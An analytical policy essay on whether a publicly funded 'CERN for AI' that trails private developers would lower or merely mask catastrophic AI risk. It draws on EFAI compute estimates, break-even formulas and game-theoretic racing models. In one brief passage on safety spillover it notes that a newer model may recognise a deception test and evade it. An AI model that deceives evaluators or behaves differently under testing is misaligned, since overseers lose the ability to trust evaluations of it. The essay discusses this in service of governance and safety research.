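# Could a trailing public AI lab give cover to unconstrained private frontier development?

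## The proposed lab and the worry about it

The frontier is the most capable general-purpose AI that exists at a given time, including systems that a company uses only internally and has never released. A handful of private companies develop these systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They train each one by adjusting a very large mathematical model, step by step, until it performs well on enormous amounts of data. The size of a training run is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on possible international institutions, describes frontier training runs as those larger than any before them. Only the largest companies can afford enough advanced chips for such runs.

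Many researchers and some governments fear that these systems could cause catastrophic harm, either because somebody misuses one or because its developers lose control of it. Governments can respond by passing laws that bind the developers. They can also found an institution of their own. The most discussed candidate is a public international AI lab, usually nicknamed a "CERN for AI", which several governments would found and steer to train or study advanced AI.

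Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Elliot Jones, in a 2024 essay for Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes it as both an international institution and a laboratory. Its member states (23 when he wrote) pool money for machines that none could afford alone, above all the Large Hadron Collider, and each has one vote on the council that governs CERN. CERN has concentrated on fundamental science rather than technical standards. It has no power over anyone else's research and never needed any, because no company was trying to build a bigger collider. A lab for AI, by contrast, would open in a field that private companies already lead.

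### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

The phrase covers several different institutions. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorted the visions into five concepts and found no consistent opinion on the form, function or purpose of such a body. Darryl Wright, in a 2023 course project for the training organisation BlueDot, complained that it was unclear whether the proposals aimed at safer or more capable AI. Four versions are worth distinguishing here because they treat private developers differently.

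A catch-up lab trains large models of its own. *CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that Europe spend €35 billion over three years on the computing, talent and organisation needed to build its own frontier models. A companion blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, sets the lab the goal of building trustworthy general-purpose AI. The motives are as much economic and strategic as protective. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for a partnership of "bridge powers", countries outside the two AI superpowers, and claims that the partnership could feasibly reach the frontier. However, in a reader comment on the newsletter Silicon Continent, a self-described co-author of a "CERN for AI" proposal reported having moved away from the idea of a publicly funded effort to compete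 directly with the leading labs, though one comment is weak evidence of a trend.

A safety research centre would study how to make frontier models safe but leave building them to others. In the Chatham House account, it would produce public goods that profit-driven companies undersupply, such as robustness benchmarks, auditing tools, and datasets for assessing harmful bias. It would need its own computing power and privileged access to the companies' models, so it would depend on the companies for much of its information.

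Shared computing is the version closest to existing policy. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, the European Commission launched InvestAI, a pledge to raise €200 billion of public and private money, including a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing sites for training AI models. According to Mobile World Live's *EC bets big on AI with €200B investment plan*, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised the capacity to "all our scientists and companies – not just the biggest". CLAIRE, the research network that published *CERN for AI*, has asked for cutting-edge research and publicly owned AI infrastructure since 2018. CLAIRE and the association euRobotics put the price at €100 billion over six years, as Science|Business reported, while a Commission source thought the most likely path was a pilot within the existing research budget, for an institute that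 would apply AI to science. The European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit lab, also relies on pooled public computing. Seven countries launched it on 2 December 2026, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*.

The most ambitious proposals describe a single merged project. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, argues for merging frontier efforts across countries and companies into one highly secure and transparent project, and notes that designs differ on whether it would replace existing developers or work beside them. Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, proposed an "Island model", in which a joint international lab would research superintelligence inside a highly secure facility. Lawfare, an American outlet on law and national security, reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis has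 supported something similar. Researcher Haydn Belfield's design, published by the Future of Life Institute (2024), goes further. It would centralise frontier training runs in one facility, add a monitoring agency, and allow only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices to import large numbers of AI chips.

With this much room in the label, a government can claim the name cheaply. Von der Leyen proposed in July 2024 a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in the manner of CERN, a plan that Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* welcomed. In Paris seven months later she said that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". Hoos and Irgens, who lead the board of CAIRNE (the present name of CLAIRE), replied in February 2026 that the Commission was playing with words. They list six attributes of the real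 CERN:

- a treaty among states;
- independence from industry and from any single government or body, secured by purely public funding;
- a governing body with one scientific and one political delegate from each country;
- large and stable funding that the treaty guarantees for decades;
- a single physical site;
- a flow of researchers who come for a time and then go home.

The gigafactories fail this test on at least two counts, because private investors will own part of them and they will be spread across several places. *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), by the university association CESAER, repeated the demand that nobody dilute or repackage the concept. The Centre for Future Generations' *the RAISE trilemma* raised a related fear that RAISE, the Commission's planned AI research body, could lack focus and end up "everything and nothing at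 once".

None of these European complaints is about catastrophic risk. Hoos and Irgens want technological sovereignty, so they propose a proper lab and don't call for rules on anyone. But they document a government announcing an institution and delivering something smaller under the same name. The worry about a public lab is based on the assumption that the same thing can happen with safety.

### The argument in premises

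Written out, the worry runs as follows.

1. The lab trails the frontier.
2. The catastrophic risk arises at the frontier.
3. The lab binds no private frontier developer.
4. The existence of the lab lowers the pressure for rules that would bind them.
5. Therefore the risk stays, while governments can claim to have acted.

Premise 1 can be checked by measuring the lag, the number of months by which a lab's best system trails the frontier. Popa-Fabre and colleagues in effect deny the premise for their own partnership. The premise needs rewording for a safety centre that trains no large models, because the relevant measure there is how early its researchers see systems built by others.

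Whether a trailing lab changes the danger at all depends on premise 2, which is a little less certain than it looks. A lab two years behind might still invent a test or training method that the companies then use. Safety spillover is the reduction in private developers' risk from adopting a public lab's research. If the spillover is large, the risk falls although every dangerous system is in a private data centre, and the conclusion fails even if premises 1 to 3 are true.

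Premise 3 holds by construction for a catch-up lab, a safety centre and shared computing. It fails for a merged project that replaces private development, and Belfield's design is meant to make it fail. It is also the premise that a legislature can make false, by adopting a binding rule on private frontier developers together with the lab, a step that may be called pairing. There are three candidate kinds of rule. A compute limit is a legal ceiling on training compute, above which the law forbids training or reserves it to one body. Licensing requires a developer to get permission before training or deploying a frontier system, and the authority can refuse or withdraw that permission. An access obligation legally requires a developer to open its models, records or premises to a public body. These rules differ considerably in strength. A compute limit can stop a training run, whereas an access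 obligation alone lets a public body see the danger but gives it no power to halt the work.

Premise 4 concerns the substitution effect, in which a softer or more visible measure makes a binding rule less likely. If the effect is real, a useless lab does harm as well as wasting money. If it is not, the lab only wastes money, and governments could found it now and legislate whenever they were ready. The case for negotiating the lab and the rule together therefore depends on premise 4 as well as premise 3.

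A little algebra shows how the premises trade off. Let p be the chance of a binding rule if there is no lab, and p − s the chance if there is one, so that s is the substitution effect. Suppose the rule would remove a share r of the risk from private developers, and the lab's spillover removes a share k whether or not the rule passes. Taking the original risk as 1, the expected risk is 1 − pr without the lab and (1 − k)(1 − (p − s)r) with it. The lab makes matters worse when

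sr > k(1 − (p − s)r).

Some invented numbers give a feel for this. If the chance of a rule is 30 per cent without the lab and 25 per cent with it, and the rule would halve the risk, then the lab has to cut private developers' risk by about 3 per cent to break even. If the rule had only a 2 per cent chance to begin with, a spillover of 1 per cent is enough even when the lab destroys that chance entirely. The worry therefore has most force where binding rules are a live prospect. Someone who thinks such rules are hopeless anyway has little reason to oppose the lab on these grounds. (The sum leaves out any risk that the lab's own models would add, which would count against a catch-up lab that succeeded.)

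### Cover, meant and unmeant

Legitimacy cover is the use of a visible institution as evidence that somebody is handling a risk while the source of the risk remains unconstrained. It may be deliberate or unintended. It is deliberate when a government backs the lab to spare its own companies from regulation, or when a company lobbies for the lab hoping to prevent a licence requirement. Proving this would require evidence of intent, while showing unintended cover requires much less. Officials may sincerely want both a lab and a law, but their budget and the minister's attention are limited, and the lab is easier to agree on. When a journalist later asks what the government is doing about AI risk, the minister can point to the lab in good faith.

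The Paris summit shows how hard it is to interpret such cases. The Commission announced its €200 billion there, and around 60 countries backed a declaration on safe and ethical AI. The declaration was not binding, but the United States and Britain still declined to sign it. Visible spending therefore coincided with an absence of new binding rules. But the United States reportedly objected to excessive regulation and to the text's multilateral language, and the gigafactories played no part in its objections. The European Union had also finished its AI Act, which is binding law, before it announced the money.

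Jones warned early on, in the Chatham House essay, that focusing on purely technical fixes to models could distract from regulation, accountability and public engagement, and that inflated expectations of a CERN-like body could backfire. His warning was fairly narrow, because the distraction comes from treating technical research as the whole job. He did not think the lab would replace regulation, and he thought it could complement treaties, standards bodies, certification and domestic law. Wright added that the CERN analogy itself could create a "false sense" that we already know how to build an international organisation equal to the problem.

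Some people who work on AI safety put the worry more bluntly and see the whole proposal as a distraction. They argue that the only politically realistic version is a catch-up lab, which would do little for safety. They assume that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will, which more research would not supply, so they would rather have states agree on red lines first. Their objection would not apply if governments could get the leading companies to pause and then develop frontier systems together in one project. The objection is therefore to a lab that leaves private development running, and Belfield's proposal largely avoids it, whatever its chances of being adopted.

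### The lab as a first step

The opposite view is that a public lab would help legislators write good rules. A legislature that wants to forbid dangerous systems has to define what makes a system dangerous, and it needs a way to measure that and public employees who can tell when a company's answer is wrong. Most people with the relevant skills now work for the companies. A public lab would give them somewhere else to work, and its benchmarks and auditing tools could later become the tests that a licence applicant has to pass. Frazier, an American law professor, describes a cycle in which regulation follows from research, and he argues that an international research body has the best odds of detecting AI risks. If he is right, the lab would raise the chance of a good rule, not lower it as premise 4 claims.

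The other main argument for a shared lab is trust. States are unlikely to accept limits that rest on a rival's measurements, but a shared lab might produce findings they all accept. The Chatham House essay notes that CERN's convention gives it the privileges and immunities of an intergovernmental organisation, which protect it from political pressure in a way national labs cannot match. Popa-Fabre and colleagues add that countries with a capable lab of their own would have more bargaining power when others negotiate the rules. The Centre for Future Generations likewise argues that the EU cannot rely on regulation alone.

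History offers some support. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) says that RAND and affiliated researchers spent roughly fifteen years working out the ideas of deterrence, crisis stability and second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack), and it credits those ideas with making nuclear governance possible. It argues that AI has no comparable vocabulary. This precedent is good support for doing research before making rules, but weaker support for building a large laboratory. The institute the paper proposes would have about fourteen resident scholars, cost some $12 million a year and need no access to companies' models. RAND's readers also worked in the government that owned the weapons, whereas a public AI lab would have to persuade either companies that are free to ignore it or legislators who can compel them.

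The lab could also fail to build the promised expertise. The Chatham House essay mentions the worry that moving safety researchers into a separate institution would take them further from the companies with the frontier systems, and that those companies would capture the institution. Fifteen years is also a long time in AI. And a faithful copy of CERN would have no particular duty to help anyone regulate, because CERN's founding purpose, in the words that Wright quotes, is research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". Frazier's cycle depends on someone carrying the findings from the laboratory to lawmakers, which the original CERN had no reason to provide for.

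## How far public labs trail private developers

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) provides a real case for checking premise 1. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it in Paris in December 2026, with the support of the European Commission. The lab has no models yet, so benchmarks can't measure how far it trails. But its founders have said how much computing power they hope to give it, which can be compared with what private developers already use.

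### The European Future AI Initiative

The lab will have private investment as well as pooled public computing, according to the French presidency's communiqué, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews reports that the states are preparing a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a legal form that lets EU countries run digital projects jointly, to hold the computing capacity. The laboratory will be a non-profit European company with the consortium as its shareholder. It will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the processor time among them. An advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs will help pick the director and the first research programmes. Operations should start in the second quarter of 2027.

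The Élysée values the resources for the first phase at over €1 billion. About €800 million of this comes from private partners over five years, among them the American chip maker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of Germany's Schwarz group. Their contribution mixes money, computing time and engineering help. The communiqué doesn't give the proportions, so nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much of the total the lab can spend on salaries. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* called the total "initial funding", which makes it sound as if it were all cash.

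The public share is even less settled. The seven states are studying whether to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one GPU, the kind of processor on which developers train AI models. The launch document doesn't name the machines or divide the hours among the states. Paperjam's *IA*, a report from Luxembourg, notes that the states have yet to fix their individual commitments.

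The founders want the lab to explore new research directions, including learning methods, simulation, tools that speed up science, and models of the physical world that predict how a scene will change after an action. This work needs more resources than a university team has and is too far from a product for many investors. Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy minister for digital affairs, told the Polish newspaper Super Express that the next AI breakthroughs should happen in Europe, not just be used there. HotNews' *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*, drawing on the news agency AFP, presented the partnership as support for a new generation of start-ups.

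The EFAI shows roughly what seven willing governments can put together when they found an AI lab. Its listed research aims do not include safety, and its founders did not announce it as a safety measure. It would be unfair to call it legitimacy cover, since nobody has offered it as the answer to catastrophic risk.

### What 100 million GPU-hours would buy

A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU-hours is about 11,400 processors running day and night. Suppose that each can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is about the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip that came out in 2022. Suppose also that a training run achieves 40 per cent of the rated speed, because processors spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. The year's total is then

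100 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the size of training runs, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. A full year of the states' hours would provide less than a third of that computing, and Grok 4 will be almost two years old when the lab opens.

Two of the assumptions may be too pessimistic, since the states could offer newer and faster processors, and the partners' computing is additional. The table includes both possibilities, with chips two and a half times as fast and the partners' entire €800 million delivered as processor time at €2 an hour, or 80 million extra hours a year. The figure for the partners is certainly too generous, because part of the €800 million is money and engineering help.

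| What the lab has | FLOP a year | Share of Grok 4's training compute | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States' hours only | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 29% | 3.5 years |
| States' hours plus partners' computing | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 52% | 1.9 years |
| States' hours on faster processors | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 72% | 1.4 years |
| Faster processors and partners' computing | 6.5 × 10²⁶ | 130% | 9 months |

If the lab started in April 2027 and did nothing else, it would complete a run of Grok 4's size in early 2028 on the most generous line and in autumn 2030 on the least generous. Those dates are two and a half to just over five years after Grok 4 came out. The lag in capability would be shorter, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing. But private developers know most of those methods too, and they can use the computing they save to train a stronger model.

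No research lab puts all its processors into a single run, and this one plans to split them among several projects. It will also need many small experiments before it starts a big run. Libnanews points out that how useful the computing hours are depends on whether the lab can group enough processors together for the most demanding experiments, and 11,400 processors scattered over several national computing centres are not equivalent to a single cluster of that size. xAI said it trained Grok 4 on Colossus, a single cluster of about 200,000 GPUs in Memphis. That is more than seventeen times the number the seven states are considering, and private developers have opened larger sites since.

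Super Express described the 100 million hours as the kind of resource needed to train the most advanced systems. On these figures, that is wrong for large language models, but it may well be right for the physical-world models and new learning methods the lab wants to study. A team can test ideas in those areas on a small scale, and nobody yet knows how much computing a good result takes.

### Europe's other public computing

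Most European public computing for AI runs through EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme. The EUROPA consortium, another European AI project, may use up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's capacity for one year, equivalent to the whole network for about nine days. Such an allocation lets a consortium train a model without buying hardware, but it expires, and the team has to apply again to train a successor.

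Each gigafactory would have about 100,000 advanced chips, around four times as many as the EU's existing "AI factories", according to European Interest's *EU’ InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI*. On the same assumptions as before (10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and 40 per cent utilisation), one gigafactory could complete a training run of Grok 4's size in under five months. Von der Leyen said in Paris that the gigafactories would make it possible to develop "the most advanced very large models", as quoted in the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Commission launches new InvestAI initiative*.

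The EU's AI gigafactories have been slow to arrive. The European Commission announced the fund for them on 11 February 2025 in *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). An informal round followed, in which companies and consortia could express interest. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that their plans added up to more than €230 billion over three to five years, according to Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence gigafactories reality*. The Commission then planned the formal call for early 2026, according to Commersant's *European Commission and the European Investment Bank Group will support the development*. Euronews reported the opening of the call in *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) on 30 July 2026, more than seventeen months after the fund was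 announced. The winners will then have to build the sites.

A gigafactory is also not a lab, because it rents or grants computing to many users and has no research team training its own model. The EFAI, or something like it, could become a large customer, but it would then compete for computing time with the companies that helped fund the gigafactory.

### Money, time and people

The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* reports that the cost of developing a frontier model multiplies by 3.5 every year. It also cites an Epoch estimate that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. At that rate of cost growth, a fixed annual budget that covers a frontier model today would cover 29 per cent of one after a year and 8 per cent after two. Private developers can't keep up with rising costs forever either, but they can raise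 new capital mid-year, whereas a group of governments has usually settled its contributions several years ahead.

The centre's own *CERN for AI* proposal gives an idea of what matching the private labs would cost: €35 billion over three years, or nearly €12 billion a year. If the EFAI's €1 billion also covers five years, the lab has about €200 million a year, part of it in kind. The proposal's annual cost is almost sixty times that. National schemes are smaller again. Germany's innovation agency SPRIND is running a €125 million competition to create three European frontier labs, according to Kooperation international's *European Sovereignty in AI*. Split equally, that would give each lab about €42 million.

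More money would not remove the delay in buying machines. One example is LUMI-AI, a publicly owned supercomputer planned for Kajaani in Finland. *AMD Wins €387.8M Europe AI Supercomputer Deal* (Hart, 2026) dates the opening of the tender to May 2025 and the signing of the contract to 31 August 2026. The machine should be running by the second half of 2027 and will cost €387.8 million, a price that *LUMI AI Factory* (Rißka) confirms. That puts at least two years between the tender and the first training run. If costs multiply by 3.5 a year, a frontier model becomes about fifteen times as expensive between May 2025 and July 2027. By contrast, xAI says it built the first stage of Colossus, with 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days.

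Public buyers are slow partly because tenders protect taxpayers from overpaying and stop officials from giving contracts to friends, and partly because several states have to approve their shares under their own procedures. The EFAI depends on the same kind of approvals and may already have lost time to them. France, Germany and the Commission had earlier planned a "European Frontier AI Initiative", also a public-private non-profit, for the first quarter of 2026. The CADE's *European leaders advance coordinated push for digital sovereignty at Berlin summit* lists frontier AI among the subjects of the Franco-German roadmap presented in Berlin. If the EFAI grew out of this plan, as its name and structure suggest, it launched about nine months late and will begin work more than a year after the original date.

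The lab will also have to recruit researchers. The announcement of the earlier initiative listed competitive salaries, scientific freedom, efficient computing and unusual data as the things it would need, and the Centre for Future Generations warned that all of them were becoming more expensive. Contributions in kind, such as GPU-hours, don't help much with salaries, so the lab will have to pay them from whatever part of the €800 million arrives as cash. It will be competing with companies that can offer shares as well.

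The centre argues that a public, non-profit lab escapes the pressure to "release or perish" and can pursue ideas that a company would drop because they wouldn't lead to a product. Some good researchers will accept lower pay for that freedom, particularly if they can publish, but they will be harder to persuade if they have to wait months for processors. The centre therefore wants Canadian, Swiss and British partners, an executive team that has built a research institute quickly before, and decisions that don't require everyone's consent. That last condition would be a large concession for governments that are each lending their own machines.

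### Starting from an open model

A public lab doesn't have to train its models from scratch, although much of this arithmetic assumes that it does. Some developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models and train them further. On Epoch's 2026 measure, the best open-weight models trail the best models overall by only about four months. A public lab could download one on its first day and use its 11,400 processors to improve it. The lag of two and a half to five years would then shrink to months.

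This is a serious reply, and it shows that a public lab need not work with obsolete models. Four-month-old capabilities are good enough for many purposes, including most safety experiments that require access to a model's internals. Further training also needs far less computing than the original run, which changes what the lab should buy.

However, four months is the minimum lag for such a lab. The private developers keep advancing while the lab does its own work. Epoch can also compare only systems to which it has some access, which leaves out those the companies still keep to themselves. For example, if the companies keep a new system to themselves for two months and the public lab needs three months to improve an open one, the lab's lag is nine months. The two- and three-month figures are invented, but neither delay is likely to be zero. Benchmarks may also overstate the open models'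 abilities if developers have tuned those models to well-known tests.

The lab would also depend on companies continuing to publish their model weights. A company can stop with its next model, and a government can forbid it to continue. Von der Leyen said at the Paris summit in December that the United States and China had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year, HotNews reported. Chinese companies have released many of the strongest open models. Building on a Chinese model would be awkward for a European lab founded to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, although it may work well scientifically.

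The open-weight route weakens premise 1 but doesn't make it false. A lab that relies on it can stay within a year of the frontier as long as someone else keeps publishing weights. It can't get ahead that way unless its researchers find something the private developers have missed.

### Competing or pretending to

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, calls anything short of real competition with the leading developers "sovereignty theatre". On this view, a country that can't build a competitive model gains little independence from owning a mediocre one, because its companies and ministries will keep using the better foreign product. His criticism is about sovereignty, but it resembles the safety worry that a trailing public lab could give cover to unconstrained private development.

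The figures above support Leicht on large language models. A lab with perhaps €200 million a year isn't competing with companies that spend billions. Macron's statement at the same summit that Europe can win the race would be hard to defend if the EFAI were Europe's only entrant, but the summit also produced a plan by the French developer Mistral AI and the Dutch equipment maker ASML for European computing capacity, and about thirty other projects worth over €3 billion.

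But Leicht's standard is too strict for a lab that isn't trying to build the same product. A physics institute isn't theatre just because it sells no reactors. If world models or new learning methods turn out to matter, a lab that studied them early will have people who understand them, and its lag in language models will be a poor measure of its value. The founders can fairly use this defence only while they describe the lab as research. Leicht's standard applies once a minister presents the lab as Europe's answer to OpenAI.

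Others accept the test and think that public money could pass it. Proposals for an "Airbus for AI" are named after the aircraft maker that European governments backed to challenge Boeing and its American rivals. Popa-Fabre and colleagues are as hopeful about their bridge powers. The €35 billion in *CERN for AI* is conceivable, since it is less than a sixth of the value of the gigafactory plans that companies put to the Commission, although an expression of interest commits nobody to pay. But Airbus had more time to catch up. It dates from 1970 and did not deliver more airliners in a year than Boeing until 2003. It could catch up slowly because aircraft designs stay in service for decades. A language model is out of date within a year or so, so a partnership that needs two years to buy its computer would have to aim at where the frontier will be when the machine opens.

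A compute limit on private developers would narrow the gap by law, with no extra spending on the public lab. The catch-up plans all rely on growth instead, and some expect the most successful work to move to private companies. The earlier Frontier AI Initiative was to give up the companies it had nurtured once "private capital can take over", and the EFAI's founders foresee spin-off companies when results are ready for use. A public lab of this kind could therefore succeed completely and still have no frontier system of its own, because its best work would belong to a new private frontier developer.

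## What a trailing lab does to the risk

A public lab with no frontier system of its own can still affect what private developers do. It could replace them, give them safety research, train the officials who regulate them, or hire their staff away. Because these channels depend on different conditions, lag weakens some more than others. The incidents that private developers disclosed in 2026 arose largely in testing and training, before release, so a public lab that waits for published models will usually encounter a danger later than the companies do.

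### Replacing private development

Risk would fall most if a public lab did all the frontier training and the companies stopped. A trailing lab can't achieve this by competing, because a company with a better model has no commercial reason to stop. A law could achieve it by reserving training above some size for the lab. The lab's lag would then matter much less, because the frontier wouldn't advance until the lab caught up.

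*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* pairs its proposed project with rules of this kind. It proposes international monitoring and limits on chip imports, much as Belfield's design does, along with national regulation that could include risk assessments and advance approval. A partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies could then carry out the frontier training runs, though without the rules it would just be one more developer.

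Replacement has to make development safer as well as public. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) argues that keeping very powerful AI secure may be beyond the private sector. It cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights. That is a good reason to involve governments. But the paper also cites the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). A merged project with that aim would end the race between companies but enter a race between states.

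### Safety spillover

A trailing lab's safety research lowers the risk from private developers only if it works on frontier systems, the companies adopt it, and they don't use the extra safety as a reason to go faster. Trailing the frontier mostly threatens the first condition. A test that catches deception in last year's model may fail on a newer model that can recognise the test. Other results stay useful longer, such as methods for securing weights or for reading what happens inside a network.

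Nobody knows how much protection this research provides, because, as Li Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that safety knowledge accumulates and remains useful for later, stronger models. If early findings become less useful as models improve, a trailing lab's work reduces risk less than that assumption implies. Gan also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that current models let researchers achieve much more on safety than they could a few years ago. If Amodei is right, a lab working with older models gives up part of that gain.

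An estimate of the spillover should include only what the companies would not have found or shared without the public lab. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that frontier developers coordinate their own safety research to avoid a race to the bottom, which would not require a public lab. It also observes that the developers are private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors. They will probably adopt a test that takes few resources sooner than one that delays a release. A public lab could narrow its lag by studying the companies' unreleased models, but it would need their consent or a rule requiring them to give access.

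### Expertise and talent

A lab could also improve the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require developers to submit frontier models to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The requirement would constrain them only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to test models in time. OpenAI has also called for institutions that can evaluate frontier AI and give policymakers reliable information.

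Lag weakens this channel least, because someone who has trained a large model, even a two-year-old one, knows what records a training run leaves, what a proper evaluation costs and where a company could hide a bad result. They may not recognise the newest kind of failure, but they will know what evidence to ask for. As with Frazier's cycle, it is harder to get that knowledge to the people who write or enforce the rules.

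*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments build expertise first, avoiding overregulation in the short term while developing the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. A public lab would suit this strategy well, but the strategy assumes that the need will become clear in time. If the first unmistakable sign of danger is a catastrophe, a cruder rule adopted earlier would have been better.

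The case that a trailing public lab would slow the frontier by hiring away talent is weak. The lab would have to take people the companies could not replace. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* mentions the companies' "ever-growing pay packages", which a public employer would struggle to match. Trailing the frontier would make recruitment harder still, because many researchers want to work on the best systems. Those most willing to accept a public salary may also be the ones most worried about safety, so hiring them could make the companies less cautious without slowing them down.

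### The trade-off as a formula

A slightly different form of the earlier inequality makes it easier to compare a lab's benefits with its political cost. The chance of a rule is still p, and the share of the risk it would remove is still r. R is now the risk without a rule, and s stands for the safety spillover, which was k before. The expected risk is

R(1 − pr)(1 − s).

In this invented example, the risk without a rule (R) is 10 per cent, a rule would cut that risk by 50 per cent (r), and the chance of a rule (p) is 40 per cent. Without a lab, the expected risk is 10% × 0.80 = 8.0%. Spillover from a lab would cut the risk by a further 5 per cent. If the lab also lowers the chance of a rule to 30 per cent, the expected risk is 10% × 0.85 × 0.95 = 8.1%, slightly higher than with no lab. If it raises the chance to 50 per cent, the expected risk is 10% × 0.75 × 0.95 = 7.1%.

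The lab breaks even when the fall in p equals

(1 − pr)/r × s/(1 − s),

which is about 8 percentage points here. The table gives the break-even fall for other rules and spillovers, with p still starting at 40 per cent.

| Share of risk the rule would remove | Spillover 1% | Spillover 5% | Spillover 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.0 points | 15.4 points | 32.6 points |
| 50% | 1.6 points | 8.4 points | 17.8 points |
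| 90% | 0.7 points | 3.7 points | 7.9 points |

A useful lab can therefore do net harm if it even slightly reduces support for a strong rule. If the available rule is weak, the lab can reduce support for it substantially and still be worth having. R cancels out of the break-even formula, so people who disagree about the size of the danger can agree about this comparison. How much a lab changes p is an empirical question about politics.

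The lab's expertise enters the formula through r. If its staff help legislators write a rule that removes 60 per cent of the risk instead of 50, the expected risk falls from 8.0 to 7.6 per cent, even with no spillover and no change in p. A spillover of 5 per cent would reduce the expected risk by the same amount.

The formula still leaves out the danger from the lab's own models. In the example, a lab that doesn't affect p reduces risk by 0.4 percentage points, so a catch-up lab whose models added that much risk would cancel its own benefit. Trying to catch up may also encourage carelessness. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants competed in a simple race. Unsafe moves earned more immediately and sped up progress, but they raised a player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The paper reports that falling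 behind drove players towards unsafe choices. A lab director whose government has promised voters a frontier model could face similar pressure, though the experiment studied individual players rather than institutions.

The formula also leaves out timing, although a rule adopted after dangerous systems arrive removes less risk than the same rule adopted a year earlier. It assumes, too, that companies behave the same way however safe their systems become.

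### Models of racing developers

Several economists modelled these reactions in 2026. Their papers help show what r and s depend on, but all the probabilities in them are model outputs, not measurements.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop at any speed from zero to a maximum. A safety threshold, which could represent alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate below that maximum. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by changing course on its own. The leader can then pause until either the safety threshold or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing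 or pausing is possible.

In this model, a public safety lab would make the threshold rise faster. That favours restraint but never rules out racing, even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities for a time, so a lab that could reveal those capabilities might also help. A catch-up lab is less promising. In the pacing equilibrium the firm behind always races, so a determined public follower close to the leader would shorten the leader's pause.

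Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attaches numbers to a similar problem. Three labs each choose what share of their computing to spend on capability research. The race lasts from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three. In the racing equilibrium, a lab accepts another month of delay only if that month cuts the industry's cumulative hazard (the monthly chances of catastrophe added up) by at least

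Nd + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, d is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds. With Gan's values, the required cut is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. A common rule slows every lab together and leaves their relative odds unchanged, so the required cut drops to d, or 0.25 per cent a month. Labs finish in 18 months when they race and 69 months when they coordinate.

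The same thing happens when N is 1, because a single lab has no competitors. In this model, a merged project with no foreign rival would therefore choose the coordinated pace without a rule, which is the best case for the replacement channel.

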